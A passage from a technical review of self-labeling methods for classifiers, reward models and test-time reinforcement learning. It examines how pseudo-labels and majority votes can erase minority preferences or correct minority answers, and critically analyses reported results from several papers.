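CReST assumes that the unlabeled data has roughly the same class proportions as the human labels. A developer could break this assumption with good intentions by adding extra messages about suicide to the seed set. If these make up 10% of the seed set but only 0.05% of real messages, distribution alignment would push the model to label about one message in ten as showing suicidal intent.

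Zhang, Li and colleagues list results for unlabeled data with reversed proportions, where the classes with the fewest human labels are the most common. FixMatch scored 62.5%, CReST 70.7% and CReST+ 62.9%. CReST improved on FixMatch because it favored classes that were common in the unlabeled data. CReST+ lost nearly all of that gain, probably because alignment pulled its predictions toward the wrong proportions.

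Later methods try to estimate the class proportions of the unlabeled data, but Tian and colleagues point out that these estimates come from an imperfect classifier. A model that misses a rare class will also underestimate how common it is.

*Fairness Without Labels* (Dong, Manzano Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) shows how much harm a wrong assumption can do. The researchers started with a model that, on a test set of mostly East Asian faces, labeled 98% of men correctly but only 49% of women. They had it label new faces, then kept equal numbers of "male" and "female" pseudo-labels.

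| Unlabeled faces | Balanced pseudo-labels | Accuracy on men | Accuracy on women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many racial groups, 47% women | No | 97.4% | 54.1% |
| Many racial groups, 47% women | Yes | 82.4% | 77.3% |
| East Asian women only | No | 88.0% | 74.6% |
| East Asian women only | Yes | 90.3% | 44.1% |

With the mixed faces, balancing raised accuracy for women by 23 points and lowered it for men by 15. When every new face belonged to a woman, balancing forced half of the labels to be "male", and all of those were wrong. But the effect of balancing depends on the training method. With a variant that adjusts the confidence threshold for each class, balancing the all-female set raised overall accuracy from 56% to 72%.

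Self-labeling without balancing also narrowed the original gap somewhat. After one round on the mixed faces with a threshold of 0.9, accuracy on women rose from 49% to 65%, while accuracy on men fell by about 4 points.

Rebalancing is also impossible if nobody has identified the group. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies a strong model that learns from a weaker model's pseudo-labels. In the paper's simplified mathematical model, if a minority group makes up the same share of the labeled and unlabeled data, the strong model always beats its teacher given enough pseudo-labels. If the shares differ, the strong model can fail to beat its teacher even with unlimited pseudo-labels, and its advantage tends to shrink as the square of the difference grows.

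The proposed remedy doesn't require knowing who is in the group. After the strong model has trained on the pseudo-labels, it trains again on the examples where it is most confident, with a loss function that limits the influence of wrong labels. This improved results in image tests with known answers. Applied to preferences, it could discard contested pairs, as a confidence threshold can.

### What carries over to preferences

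The classification experiments apply most closely to rare criteria with a right answer. If nearly everyone agrees on which reply to a suicidal message is better, the developer can keep all of the model's labels on such messages and only some of its labels on ordinary ones, as CReST does with rare and common classes. The developer has to define these categories first, because a preference label only records whether the first or second response won. If the order of the responses is random, each wins half the time, so balancing those labels would not help rare prompts.

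Finding the rare prompts is also hard. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the messages with signs of suicidal intent and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. If 0.05% of messages have such signs, only about 31% of the flagged messages would have them.

The results on weak groups should also carry over where a right answer exists, as with the iPhone PIN request in African American Language. A developer can check whether self-labeling hurts such a group by collecting human labels on a separate set of the group's comparisons and measuring accuracy before and after self-labeling. A drop in accuracy is enough to show harm, although calculating the full benefit ratio would require human labels for every comparison.

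The fourth necklace annotator's case is different because it has no true label, which recall and precision need. A model that always picks the short answer scores 100% if the majority's choice counts as true, and 75%, the best possible score, if each person's vote counts. Accuracy therefore can't show whether the model preserved the long answer's 25% share.

The error limit of Zhu and colleagues also doesn't distinguish pseudo-labels that erase the minority from those that preserve it, because the sum of η and s is the same in both cases. A hard label for the short answer adds 25 percentage points to η, since it differs from the true 75% to 25% split, and nothing to s. An accurate soft label adds the 25 points to s instead.

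Distribution alignment wouldn't help the long answer either. If the model already gives it a 25% chance on every pair, the average prediction matches the votes and alignment changes nothing, but every hard label still favors the short answer. The developer could instead force a quarter of the hard labels to favor the long answer, choosing the pairs where the model scores it highest. The overall share would then match the votes, but the next model might learn that people want long answers about watches and short ones about necklaces, which none of the annotators said.

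## Experiments that self-label human preferences

Experiments on self-labeled preferences usually report averages, such as how often a reward model matches recorded choices or how often an AI judge favors a policy's responses. A few also break the results down by type of prompt or by user, and these breakdowns are the closest thing to direct evidence on whose judgments survive.

### One reward model for everyone

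He and colleagues call their version of the loop semi-supervised reward modeling (SSRM). They pooled eight public datasets, about 700,000 comparisons, and hid most of the labels. Gemma-2B started with a quarter of the labels (175,000) and Meta's Llama3-8B with a sixteenth (43,750). Both then went through three rounds of hard labeling with the 0.8 threshold. A third model, PairRM, has only 0.4 billion parameters but was already a reward model. It trained only on its own labels for a different set of 990,000 pairs. Some of the eight datasets, including UltraFeedback, contain AI judgments, so the seed labels are only partly human.

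The published algorithm starts each round from the previous round's model. In the experiments, however, He and colleagues restarted every round from the same original checkpoint because they expected repeated training to cause overfitting. One round could therefore influence the next only through its labels.

They tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in four categories (Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning). According to He and colleagues, Chat tends to favor longer responses and Chat Hard simpler ones. A model that has learned "longer is better" should therefore do well on Chat and badly on Chat Hard, so Chat Hard can stand in for a criterion that conflicts with the dominant one. The substitute is imperfect because Chat Hard's 456 pairs have intended right answers, so a low score doesn't mean that the model goes against the preferences of an outvoted group of people.

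| Accuracy on Chat Hard | Gemma-2B | Llama3-8B | PairRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment | 50.0% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| After the seed labels | 36.0% | 40.8% | No seed |
| After round 1 | 37.1% | 52.9% | 43.2% |
| After round 2 | 37.1% | 64.0% | 38.4% |
| After round 3 | 35.7% | 59.2% | 43.0% |
| With all original labels instead | 37.5% | 65.4% | Not tested |

Gemma-2B did badly on Chat Hard before it labeled any data. It started at 50%, the score expected from guessing, so it had no knowledge of the criterion to lose. After training on the seed labels, it judged 91% of Chat pairs correctly but only 36% of Chat Hard pairs. These results barely changed with self-labeling or with training on all the original labels. Using 525,000 more human labels instead of pseudo-labels would have raised the Chat Hard score by about 2 points, which is within the test's margin of error.

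The original labels can't be the whole problem either, because Llama3-8B reached 65% with the same 700,000 labels. He et al. blame Gemma-2B's size, arguing that a small model has to do worse in one category to do better in the other.

Llama3-8B also got worse after training on the seed labels, but self-labeling reversed the drop. By the third round it scored 59.2%, the same as in a separate test with 175,000 original labels and no self-labeling. On this category, adding the pseudo-labels gave the same score as adding about 130,000 original labels.

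A model that is wrong about most Chat Hard pairs can still produce labels that help the next model do better. One likely reason is that the threshold admitted only about 51,000 of the 656,000 unlabeled pairs in the first round, and the model probably labeled most of those correctly. Longer training may be another reason, since each round makes one pass through its data and more labels mean more training. He et al. didn't test how well Llama3-8B would have done with longer training on the 43,750 seed labels alone.

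Chat Hard still gained the least relative to what full labeling would have achieved. Its benefit ratio was 75%, compared with 88% or more for the other three categories, though that gap is small enough to be noise. Between the second and third rounds, accuracy on Chat Hard fell by 5 points while the four-category average rose from 82.8% to 84.2%, so choosing the round with the best average would have meant accepting lower accuracy on Chat Hard.

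PairRM is the only one of the three whose accuracy on Chat Hard fell during self-labeling itself. It dropped by 10 points, or 47 pairs, while PairRM's average accuracy rose from 58.0% to 70.1%. Nearly all of that rise came from Safety, where accuracy went from 40% to 89%. Each category counts for a quarter of the average, so Safety raised the average by 12 points and Chat Hard lowered it by less than 3.

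PairRM's training data contained no human labels, so nothing in it could correct a mistake that the model kept repeating. But He and colleagues never trained PairRM on the original labels for the new pairs, and those labels might have caused the same drop, as they did for Gemma-2B.

### Better calibration can hide contested pairs

He and colleagues also checked whether Gemma-2B's growing confidence was justified. After the seed training, the model was underconfident, with most of its predictions close to 50%. After three rounds, its predictions were more confident and matched the recorded labels more closely. He and colleagues conclude that the later pseudo-labels were more accurate.

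This is decent evidence that the model wasn't just becoming more confident in its errors. It doesn't settle what happened to contested pairs, because calibration is also an average. Suppose a model gives its choice a 90% probability on 300 pairs. If people agree with that choice 97.5% of the time on 200 of the pairs and 75% of the time on the 100 contested ones, the model is right 90% of the time overall and looks perfectly calibrated. All 100 contested pairs would pass the 0.8 threshold, although an accurate prediction of 75% would have excluded them.

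Even in the third round, more than half of the unlabeled pairs stayed below the threshold for both Gemma-2B and Llama3-8B. He et al. don't report whether these were mostly pairs that people disagree about or pairs that were difficult for the models, and it would be impossible to tell from a dataset that stores only the winner of each pair.

### Policies that label their own responses

Spread Preference Annotation (SPA), by Kim and colleagues, and Stackelberg Self-Annotation (SSAPO), by Chu and colleagues, both start from 2,000 UltraFeedback labels. The policy then labels its own responses to 58,000 new prompts over three rounds. SSAPO also changes how the next round uses the new labels.

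| Training of Mistral-7B | Preference labels | Win rate against GPT-4 | Length-adjusted win rate | MT-Bench score (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.7% | 7.6% | 6.34 |
| DPO on the seed set | 2,000 | 7.7% | 9.0% | 6.81 |
| DPO on all of UltraFeedback | About 60,000 | 10.0% | 11.8% | 6.87 |
| SPA | 2,000 | 21.1% | 15.4% | 6.94 |
| SSAPO | 2,000 | 35.8% | 24.4% | 6.68 |

Both methods had higher win rates than a model trained on thirty times as many labels. But on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn tasks that GPT-4 scores, the differences are small, and SSAPO did worse than training on the seed set alone.

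Neither paper could report results by annotator group, because GPT-4 supplied the labels in their data. Average win rates also wouldn't show whether a method had kept or erased some group's preferences.

Kim and colleagues report that responses grew longer with training, which they acknowledge some users may not want. The average response went from 901 characters before any preference training to 1,802 after the seed training and 2,749 after two rounds of SPA, even though they limited the responses used for training to 300 tokens, or about 900 characters by their estimate. When they subtracted a penalty for length while labeling, responses were 11% shorter after two rounds, but the win rate fell from 19.9% to 18.2%.

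Length is the most common reason for disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, so this trend favors one side of a common dispute. For the necklace question, it favors the minority. Someone who wanted the 53-word answer would probably get a much longer one, even if most people agreed with them.

Longer responses can also be worse in ways that an average score doesn't show. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, a model without preference training was asked who Larry Page is and correctly wrote that he graduated from the University of Michigan. After SPA, the answer was several times as long and incorrectly stated that he earned his bachelor's degree at Stanford. SPA raised MT-Bench scores for most kinds of task, but it barely changed the coding score and lowered the math score.

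### How much the final policy owes to the seed labels

If self-labeling spreads the seed set's judgments, changing the seed set should change the result. Some of Kim and colleagues' tests suggest it does. After two rounds, the win rate was 11.3% with about 480 seed labels, 19.9% with 2,000 and 23.8% with about 6,000.

SPA's win rate also depends on how it scores responses. In a test of the second round, the win rate was 19.6% when SPA scored each response by how much its probability had risen since before the seed training, 17.7% when it used the rise since the previous round, and 12.4% when it used the policy's probabilities alone. The first version may have worked best because it alone keeps the full effect of the seed training in every label.

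But win rates can rise without any seed labels. Kim and colleagues also applied SPA to a version of Mistral-7B that its developer had already trained to follow instructions. The model learned only from its own labels, and its win rate rose from 6.3% to 9.8%. A higher win rate is therefore weak evidence that the judgments in a seed set have survived.

To test the effect of noisy labels, Chu and colleagues reversed 500 of the 2,000 seed labels and ran SSAPO again. Mistral-7B's win rate fell from 31.9% to 18.5%, but Llama3-8B's rose from 40.1% to 46.7%. Chu and colleagues suggest that the wrong labels kept Llama3-8B from overfitting to a small seed set. Whatever the reason, the benchmark can't show whether a model kept the judgments in its seed labels, because a model's score can rise after a quarter of those labels are reversed.

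### What robustness to wrong labels covers

SSAPO is designed to keep bad pseudo-labels from harming the training. Each label implies a margin, which is the winner's score minus the loser's. SSAPO shifts these margins by a distance of at most ε on average, choosing the shifts that make the policy's loss as large as possible, and trains the policy to reduce that loss.

The movement this permits is far too small to protect people whose votes the labels misrepresent. A 75% preference corresponds to a margin of 1.1, and reversing the label changes it to −1.1, a distance of 2.2. Reversing a quarter of such labels requires an average movement of 0.55. Chu and colleagues recommend an ε of 0.01, which is enough to reverse about one label in 220. The adversary also has no information about who gave which label, so it can't concentrate on one group.

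Chu and colleagues quote a result that makes the protection look even weaker. If the adversary can move individual margins any distance, with only the average move limited, its best attack adds exactly ε to the loss of every policy. This doesn't change which policy is best, so in that case the adversary has no effect on training. Their actual method keeps the margins within a limited range and approximates the loss with six straight lines, so any benefit must come from those changes. The adversary does seem to help, since the length-adjusted win rate was 19.8% without it and 23.2% with an ε of 0.05.

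### One cutoff for everyone

Lee and colleagues need even fewer labels. With 1% of UltraFeedback as the seed set, their version of Mistral-7B beat baselines trained on 10%. They choose the score cutoff that would misclassify the fewest responses in the seed set. They prove that a cutoff can separate the winners from the losers with high probability if the two sets of scores are far enough apart.

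This is difficult when people disagree. If 25% of people prefer long answers about necklaces, long answers win some comparisons and lose others, but a cutoff on a shared score must put them all on the same side. The cutoff with the fewest errors puts them on the losing side. Self-labeling then marks all similar long answers in the unlabeled data as bad, even for the people who prefer them.

### Different labels for different users

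A newer method, *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), avoids this by letting the same response count as good for one user and bad for another. It starts with a few labeled comparisons from each user and a large shared pool of unlabeled single responses. Before it can label these responses, it has to solve a problem with the scores.

Training on pairs uses only the difference between the two scores for a prompt, so it doesn't determine how high those scores should be overall. Xu and colleagues give an example in which the winner and loser score 101 and 100 on one prompt and 1 and 0 on another. The model ranks both pairs correctly, but a cutoff of 50 would label both responses to the first prompt good and both responses to the second bad.

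Their solution, *score centering*, adds a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = average over labeled pairs of ((winner's score + loser's score) / 2)²

The penalty pushes the average score of each pair toward zero. If both averages in the example were exactly zero, the responses in each pair would score 0.5 and −0.5, and a cutoff of zero would label all four correctly.

Centering has a weakness when none of the candidates suits the user, because the better of two poor responses gets a positive score, just like the better of two good ones. If a religious user had to choose between two secular replies about a personal loss, similar secular replies might later count as good for that user.

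Next, the method fits a separate calibration curve for each user. It uses all the responses in that user's labeled comparisons to estimate the probability that a response with a given score was a winner. The estimate can never fall as the score rises. A response from the shared pool gets the label "good" if the estimate is above a threshold τ and "bad" if it is below 1 − τ. Otherwise the method leaves the response out for that user. On most of the datasets, τ was 0.8 or 0.9.

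Suppose the fourth necklace annotator had labeled 25 comparisons and usually chose the longer response. A long answer about watches might then have an estimate of 0.9 for this annotator and 0.1 for the other three. It would enter the training data as good for this annotator and bad for the others. Because the model scores responses separately for each user, the three low estimates wouldn't override the high one.

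The curves are rough, though. With 12 comparisons, a user's curve is based on 24 responses, and only five of those might be at its top end. If the true share of winners at that end were 75%, all five would be winners about 24% of the time, and the method would then treat similar responses as certainly good.

The first training round uses only human labels. In later rounds, human labels carry 60% to 80% of the weight, however many pseudo-labels there are. Each round also starts from a freshly initialized scoring layer, and the calibration curves use only human labels. There are therefore fewer ways for later rounds to reinforce a wrong pseudo-label than in SPA, which uses its seed labels only at the start.

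### How much of the gain comes from self-labeling

Xu and colleagues tested PerSPL on four datasets, two of them with real users. The more relevant of those two is Chatbot Arena, which records people's choices between two chatbots' responses. The experiment had 19 "seen" users, who each supplied 25 labeled comparisons for the main training, and 19 "unseen" users, who each supplied 12 afterward. PerSPL correctly predicted 83.0% of the seen users' other choices and 81.0% of the unseen users'. The best earlier method overall, LoRe, reached 81.3% and 78.4%.

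The dataset has only 571 test comparisons, or about 15 per user, so the overall improvement of 2.2 points amounts to 12 or 13 comparisons. Xu and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.8 to 3.2 points, but it comes from dividing the same 38 people into the two groups in five different ways, so we can infer little from it about how the method would do with other people.

Self-labeling explains only part of PerSPL's advantage over LoRe, which uses the same kind of scoring layer but no pseudo-labels. On Reddit TLDR, where people chose between summaries of posts, LoRe predicted 65.3% of seen users' choices. In ablations, which switch off parts of the method, PerSPL reached 69.5% with human labels alone and 70.7% with centering and pseudo-labels, so most of the improvement came from other differences in training. There is no such breakdown for Chatbot Arena.

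In the four settings with a full breakdown, centering without pseudo-labels changed accuracy for seen users by at most 0.1 points. Pseudo-labels without centering lowered it by 2.9 to 6.5 points. Using both raised it by 0.5 to 1.8 points, so labeling responses on an inconsistent scale hurt accuracy more than labeling them on a good scale helped.

For unseen users, pseudo-labels added between 0.0 and 0.6 points, and in three of the four settings the interval included zero. Self-labeling would be most useful for people with little feedback to give, but here they gained the least.

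Abstention had little effect on average accuracy. On HelpSteer2, Xu and colleagues lowered the confidence threshold τ from 0.6 to 0.5, so that effectively every response was labeled, and accuracy fell by 0.19 points. They warn that filtering by confidence can overrepresent easy responses, and write that they haven't measured how accurate or common the pseudo-labels are for different subgroups.

### Whether unusual users gain

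Two of the datasets have simulated users, which lets Xu and colleagues control how much the users differ. In PersonalLLM, each user is a weighted mix of ten reward models, and more uneven weights give users sharper and more varied tastes.

| Differences between users | One model for everyone | LoRe | PerSPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 88.9% | 94.3% | 95.6% |
| Medium | 82.0% | 91.9% | 93.3% |
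| Largest | 81.7% | 91.9% | 92.9% |

Personalization helps more when people differ more. PerSPL's lead over the single model grows from about 7 points to 11, but its lead over LoRe stays between 1.0 and 1.4 points, so there's no sign that PerSPL's additions help more in a more varied population. These figures are averages over all users, so they don't show whether the people with the rarest tastes did better or worse than the rest.

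The method may represent some unseen users poorly. On Chatbot Arena, it learns two scoring rules from the seen users and describes every user as a mix of the two. The two weights add up to 100%, so the method can adjust only one number to fit an unseen user. If one rule favored detail and the other brevity, neither would fit a user who mainly cared about religious tone. And if 5% of people shared some taste, there would be a 38% chance that none of the 19 seen users had it.

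The method also can't calibrate without labels from users. Lee and colleagues estimate that experts need 5 to 10 minutes per comparison, so 12 comparisons would take an expert one to two hours. Ordinary users choosing between chatbot answers would be much faster, but many would never compare any. The 38 people in the Chatbot Arena test were included because they had made unusually many comparisons.

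Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, measured minority users separately in PersonalLLM and DSP. In PersonalLLM, they counted the 15% of users whose preferences had the least support as the minority. In DSP, the minority was users with one of three rare preference types, who together make up 15%.

| Method | PersonalLLM, minority | PersonalLLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
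| One model for everyone | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| GPO | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| VPL | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| P-RLHF | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Extra weight on minority users | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

GPO, VPL and P-RLHF are personalized methods. GPO's 34% accuracy for minority users on PersonalLLM is well below guessing, which suggests that it mostly assigned them the majority's preferences. Its accuracy over all users was still 81%. Xu and colleagues also compare PerSPL with GPO and VPL, among other methods, using averages over users. So personalization doesn't guarantee accurate predictions for unusual users, and an average wouldn't reveal poor ones.

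PAFO changes which model supplies the labels. It first trains a reward model on everyone's comparisons, then trains a separate copy further on each minority group's comparisons. For every pair, the model for that user's group provides a soft label, and a single final model learns from these labels and the human ones. The developer needs to know users' groups during training but not afterward.

Compared with P-RLHF, minority accuracy rose by 1.0 point on PersonalLLM and fell by 0.1 on DSP when the model trained on everybody produced all the soft labels. When the specialists produced them, it rose by 4.7 and 4.8 points. This is the clearest evidence here that a model's labels reproduce the judgments of the people who dominated its training data.

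On PersonalLLM, the final model predicted only 75.0% of the minority's choices, compared with 86.7% for the minority specialist. That specialist predicted only 74.5% of the majority's choices, so combining the two specialists gives up most of its advantage with the minority. The minority scores also appear to be based on about 300 test comparisons, which gives each a standard error of about 2.5 points. PAFO's 1.7-point lead over simply giving minority users extra weight could therefore easily be due to chance.

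Another use of a majority's model is to find where it fails. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) uses a general reward model to score comparisons labeled by a cultural minority, then trains only on the pairs where the model disagrees with those labels, about a third to a half of the data. A confidence threshold would tend to do the opposite, because it favors pairs that fit the model's existing predictions.

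The disadvantage is that filtering for disagreement also selects mistakes. Suppose 400 of a group's 1,000 labels are for pairs on which the group really differs from the majority, and 10% of all the labels are mistakes. If the general model always predicts the majority's choice, the filter keeps 360 correct labels and 60 mistakes, which raises the share of mistakes from 10% to 14%.

*When Preferences Diverge* (2025), a paper on image generators, treats minority labels as harmful noise. Its method still trains reasonably well when 30% of the labels have been flipped. Without a record of who gave each label, a flipped label looks the same as a sincere dissenting one, so the method could probably also ignore a real minority that gave 30% of the labels.

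PAFO relabels pairs that people have already judged, so it doesn't test what happens when a model labels new data. PerSPL labels new data but doesn't report results for minority users. Since both use PersonalLLM, the two tests would be easy to combine. A researcher could take PerSPL's 100 seen users, pick the 15 whose preferences have the least support, and compare accuracy on their preferences with and without pseudo-labels. Each user has 1,000 test comparisons, enough to measure accuracy for that user with a standard error of about 1 point.

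## Experiments that use the majority answer as the label

Math problems, like the classification data, have known answers, so researchers can tell whether an answer that disappears during self-labeling was right or wrong. These experiments have no human seed set, and "minority" here means an answer that the model gives less often than another answer.

These experiments use test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *TTRL*. A model trains on the questions it will later be tested on, but without their answers. It writes 64 responses to each question, and the most common final answer becomes the pseudo-label, even if it has less than half of the votes. Responses that match the label earn a reward of 1, and all others earn 0. The model then trains on 32 of the responses, which makes the rewarded ones more likely, and the vote is repeated the next time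 the model sees the question.

Average accuracy can rise a lot. Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, and from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, 30 harder questions from an American competition.

### One question with 64 answers

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 12. In 64 responses, the model answers 12 twenty times and 15 twenty-six times, and the other 18 responses are scattered over many numbers. The label is 15 because it is the most common answer, so the 20 correct responses receive no reward, and neither do the 18 scattered ones.

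He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what happens to the winning answer's share, p, if training fully adjusts to one vote:

new p = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

As in DPO, β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from an earlier policy, here the current one. With β = 1, the wrong answer's share grows from 41% to 65%, 83% and 93% over three votes, while the correct answer falls from 20 of 64 responses to about 12, 6 and 2. Real training moves only part of the way after each vote, so the shift takes longer. He, Zuo and colleagues prove that if the same answer keeps winning and every update raises its share, that share approaches 100%.

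If the model's true probabilities match the 20 and 26 responses, the correct answer would win a first vote on 64 fresh responses about 17% of the time. A full update would then give the correct answer 55% and the wrong answer 26%, so the correct answer would probably keep winning. One random draw could therefore decide whether the model ends up right or wrong on this question. With smaller updates, the model would need several lucky draws to end up right.

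Zuo and colleagues argue that wrong labels do less harm than one might expect, because a wrong response that differs from the wrong label still gets a reward of 0, as it should. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, only 37% of the labels were right at first, but 92% of the rewards were. However accurate the rewards are overall, a correct minority still goes unrewarded, because every correct response gets 0 when the label is wrong.

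### Why the average can rise anyway

Training on one question can also change the answers to others. He, Zuo and colleagues trained a small model on 25 questions, one at a time, rewarding confident responses instead of using votes. The model's most likely answer changed between right and wrong on only three. But when they trained it on questions where the highest-reward response was mostly wrong, its answers to two unseen questions changed from wrong to right.

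They then used majority votes on 32 questions, chosen because the model's most common answer was wrong on nearly all of them. After 100 steps, none of the labels was correct, yet scores on two other sets of competition questions had improved. A rising average is therefore little evidence that the labels are right. Similarly, a preference-trained model's win rate is of little use for working out whose judgments it learned.

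Stability also depended on the number of questions. Training stayed stable with 128 or fewer, but with 512 or more the model's answers increasingly agreed with one another while its accuracy fell. *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* similarly warns that the method's behavior depends strongly on the test-time data.

### Tracking each question

In May 2026, Lin, Kuai and colleagues published *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, which follows individual questions through training. They used three small models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, on MATH-500 and on questions from the AMC and the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. For each question, they compared the average share of correct responses at the first three checkpoints with the average at the last five.

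| Category | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end | Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 70% or more | 60% or more | 2.8% | 63.0% |
| Learned | Below 15% | 50% or more | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Degraded | 50% or more | Over 20 points lower | 53.8% | 13.8% |
| Marginally degraded | 15% to 70% | Over 15 points lower | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| Marginally stable | 15% to 70% | At most 15 points lower, or higher | 0.4% | 0.4% |
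| Always wrong | Below 15% | Below 50% | 36.4% | 20.2% |

(The marginally stable figures are what remains after the other five.)

Over all three models on MATH-500 and AIME 2025, 21.6% of questions degraded and 0.7% were learned. Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500 accounts for 269 of the about 343 degraded cases, out of 1,590 in total. Without that pairing, the degraded share would be about 7%. Stronger models degraded far less. On MATH-500, Qwen3-4B already answered 74.4% of questions reliably and lost only 0.8% of questions.

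The definitions also make losses easier to find than gains. A question that falls from 50% to 29% counts as degraded, while one that rises from 20% to 100% counts as marginally stable, not learned.

### Whether the average and the losses fit together

Lin and colleagues report that Llama-3.2-3B's average accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 43.9% to 52.1% while 53.8% of questions degraded. They conclude that the average hides the damage. The definitions would allow both results if the losses were small. For example, if accuracy fell by 25 points on each of 54% of questions, gains of about 47 points on the rest would raise the average by 8.

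But the reported losses were large. Degraded questions fell by 63 points on average, which alone lowers the overall average by 34 points. For the overall average to finish 8 points higher, the other questions would need to gain about 91 points each. Most of those questions were always wrong, with an average change of zero. Final accuracy would be about 31%, not 52.1%, even with the most favorable values that the categories and average changes permit.

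So the two results can't describe the same responses at the same point in training. The 52.1% may come from an earlier checkpoint than the question-by-question comparison, or the two measures may differ in some other way. Until the reason is clear, the 53.8% is weak evidence that an average can rise while results on most questions get worse.

In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found much less damage with the same model and benchmark. Late in training, the model still solved about 90% of the questions that its initial majority had answered correctly. That run appears to use their own version of the method, so the comparison isn't exact. But their run of the ordinary method also ended well, at 57.4%, after 40 passes through the questions, compared with 30 for Lin and colleagues.

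### The extinction window

Lin and colleagues' other main finding is that a correct answer can still become the majority early in training, a period they call the correct-answer extinction window. The *flip rate*, which is how often a question's majority answer changes from one step to the next, is high during this period and collapses as one answer takes over. For Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500, correct answers made up 41.1% of samples while the flip rate was high and 3.3% after it collapsed.

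The fall from 41.1% to 3.3% probably describes only questions that ended up degraded or always wrong, since the model couldn't have scored near 52.1% if it applied to all questions. Choosing questions because they ended badly guarantees a decline, so these numbers are better evidence of when correct answers disappear than of how often they do.

A low flip rate also doesn't reveal which answer won. It falls in the same way when the model settles on the right one.

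### Three ways to protect the minority answer

Lin and colleagues combine three remedies in a method called TTRL-Guard:

- **Smaller rewards while the label is unstable.** If the majority answer changed in two of the last five steps, the reward drops by 20%. It drops by 44% if the current winner also has more than 60% of the votes.
- **Small rewards for common minority answers.** While the label is unstable, any losing answer with at least a quarter of the votes earns a little. The correct answer in the 64-response example would qualify with 31%.
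- **Skipped updates.** If a question was once contested but one answer now dominates, the method skips 70% of its updates, up to a limit. This slows further damage without reversing it.

| Average accuracy on four benchmarks | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.3% | 36.3% | 19.3% |
| Ordinary majority-vote training | 24.1% | 42.3% | 57.6% |
| With smaller rewards only | 27.1% | 44.6% | 58.6% |
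| With minority rewards only | 27.6% | 44.1% | 59.5% |
| With skipped updates only | 26.8% | 43.6% | 59.0% |
| With all three | 29.2% | 45.5% | 59.7% |

Each remedy helped a little by itself, and rewarding minority answers helped most for two of the three models. But the averages give 30 AIME questions as much weight as all of MATH-500. Most of Qwen2.5-7B's gain from the full method came from AIME 2025, where the improvement amounts to two or three questions. On MATH-500, its accuracy rose by only 1 point.

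For Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500, the full method reduced the share of degraded and marginally degraded questions from 60.2% to 28.0%. The share of learned questions rose only from 0.2% to 0.8%, so the method mainly preserved correct answers that the model already gave. Its final accuracy of 57.3% is below the 61.6% that Zuo and colleagues reported for ordinary training with only 10 passes. Stopping earlier might work as well as the remedies, although the two experiments also differed in other settings.

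The minority reward would do little to preserve a stable difference in taste. Suppose a model judges the same pair of necklace answers 64 times and picks the long one 30% of the time. The short answer would win the majority vote almost every time, so the label would almost never flip and the reward would almost never apply. The reward is designed for close votes, and it favors a common wrong answer as readily as a correct one.

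### What more samples can fix

A majority label can be wrong for two reasons. The model may usually give the right answer but happen to produce an unlucky sample, or it may usually give the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues separate the two for questions with two possible answers. If each response is correct with probability ρ, then the chance that the majority of m responses differs from the answer the model usually gives is at most

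e^(−2m(ρ − 1/2)²)

This limit shrinks quickly as m grows, but it measures only how closely the vote reflects the model. The table gives the actual chance of a wrong label.

| Responses per vote | Model is right 60% of the time | Model is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 21% | 79% |
| 63 | 5% | 95% |
| 255 | Under 0.1% | Over 99.9% |

Drawing more samples makes the majority vote more likely to select the model's most probable answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. In the 64-response example, the correct answer has a 17% chance of winning the first vote. With 640 responses, that chance would be about 0.2%.

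Wang and colleagues saw the second kind of failure when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on AIME 2025. The labels were almost all wrong from the start, and the model's agreement with itself approached 100% while its accuracy fell to zero. They write that a wrong underlying majority generally can't be identified without outside supervision, so their method addresses only unlucky samples, by making more cautious updates when the vote is close.

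The necklace dispute involves neither kind of error. If a model has learned the 75% to 25% split, taking more votes from it only makes the label more certain to leave out the 25%.

### Checking answers with tools

Outside evidence can overturn a wrong majority. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Liao, Röhrich and colleagues have a language model turn each response's reasoning into a short program and run it. If the program's result matches the response's answer, that response gets extra votes. The best setting for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gave each matching response five votes instead of one.

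The checks are unreliable. For that model, only 39% of the responses that passed were correct, and 52% of the correct responses passed. Combined with the checker's overall accuracy of 73%, this implies that about a fifth of wrong responses also passed. Such a checker could still make the correct answer win in the 64-response example. About 10 of the 20 correct responses would pass, giving the correct answer 60 votes in total, while about 5 of the 26 responses with the answer 15 would pass, giving that answer 46.

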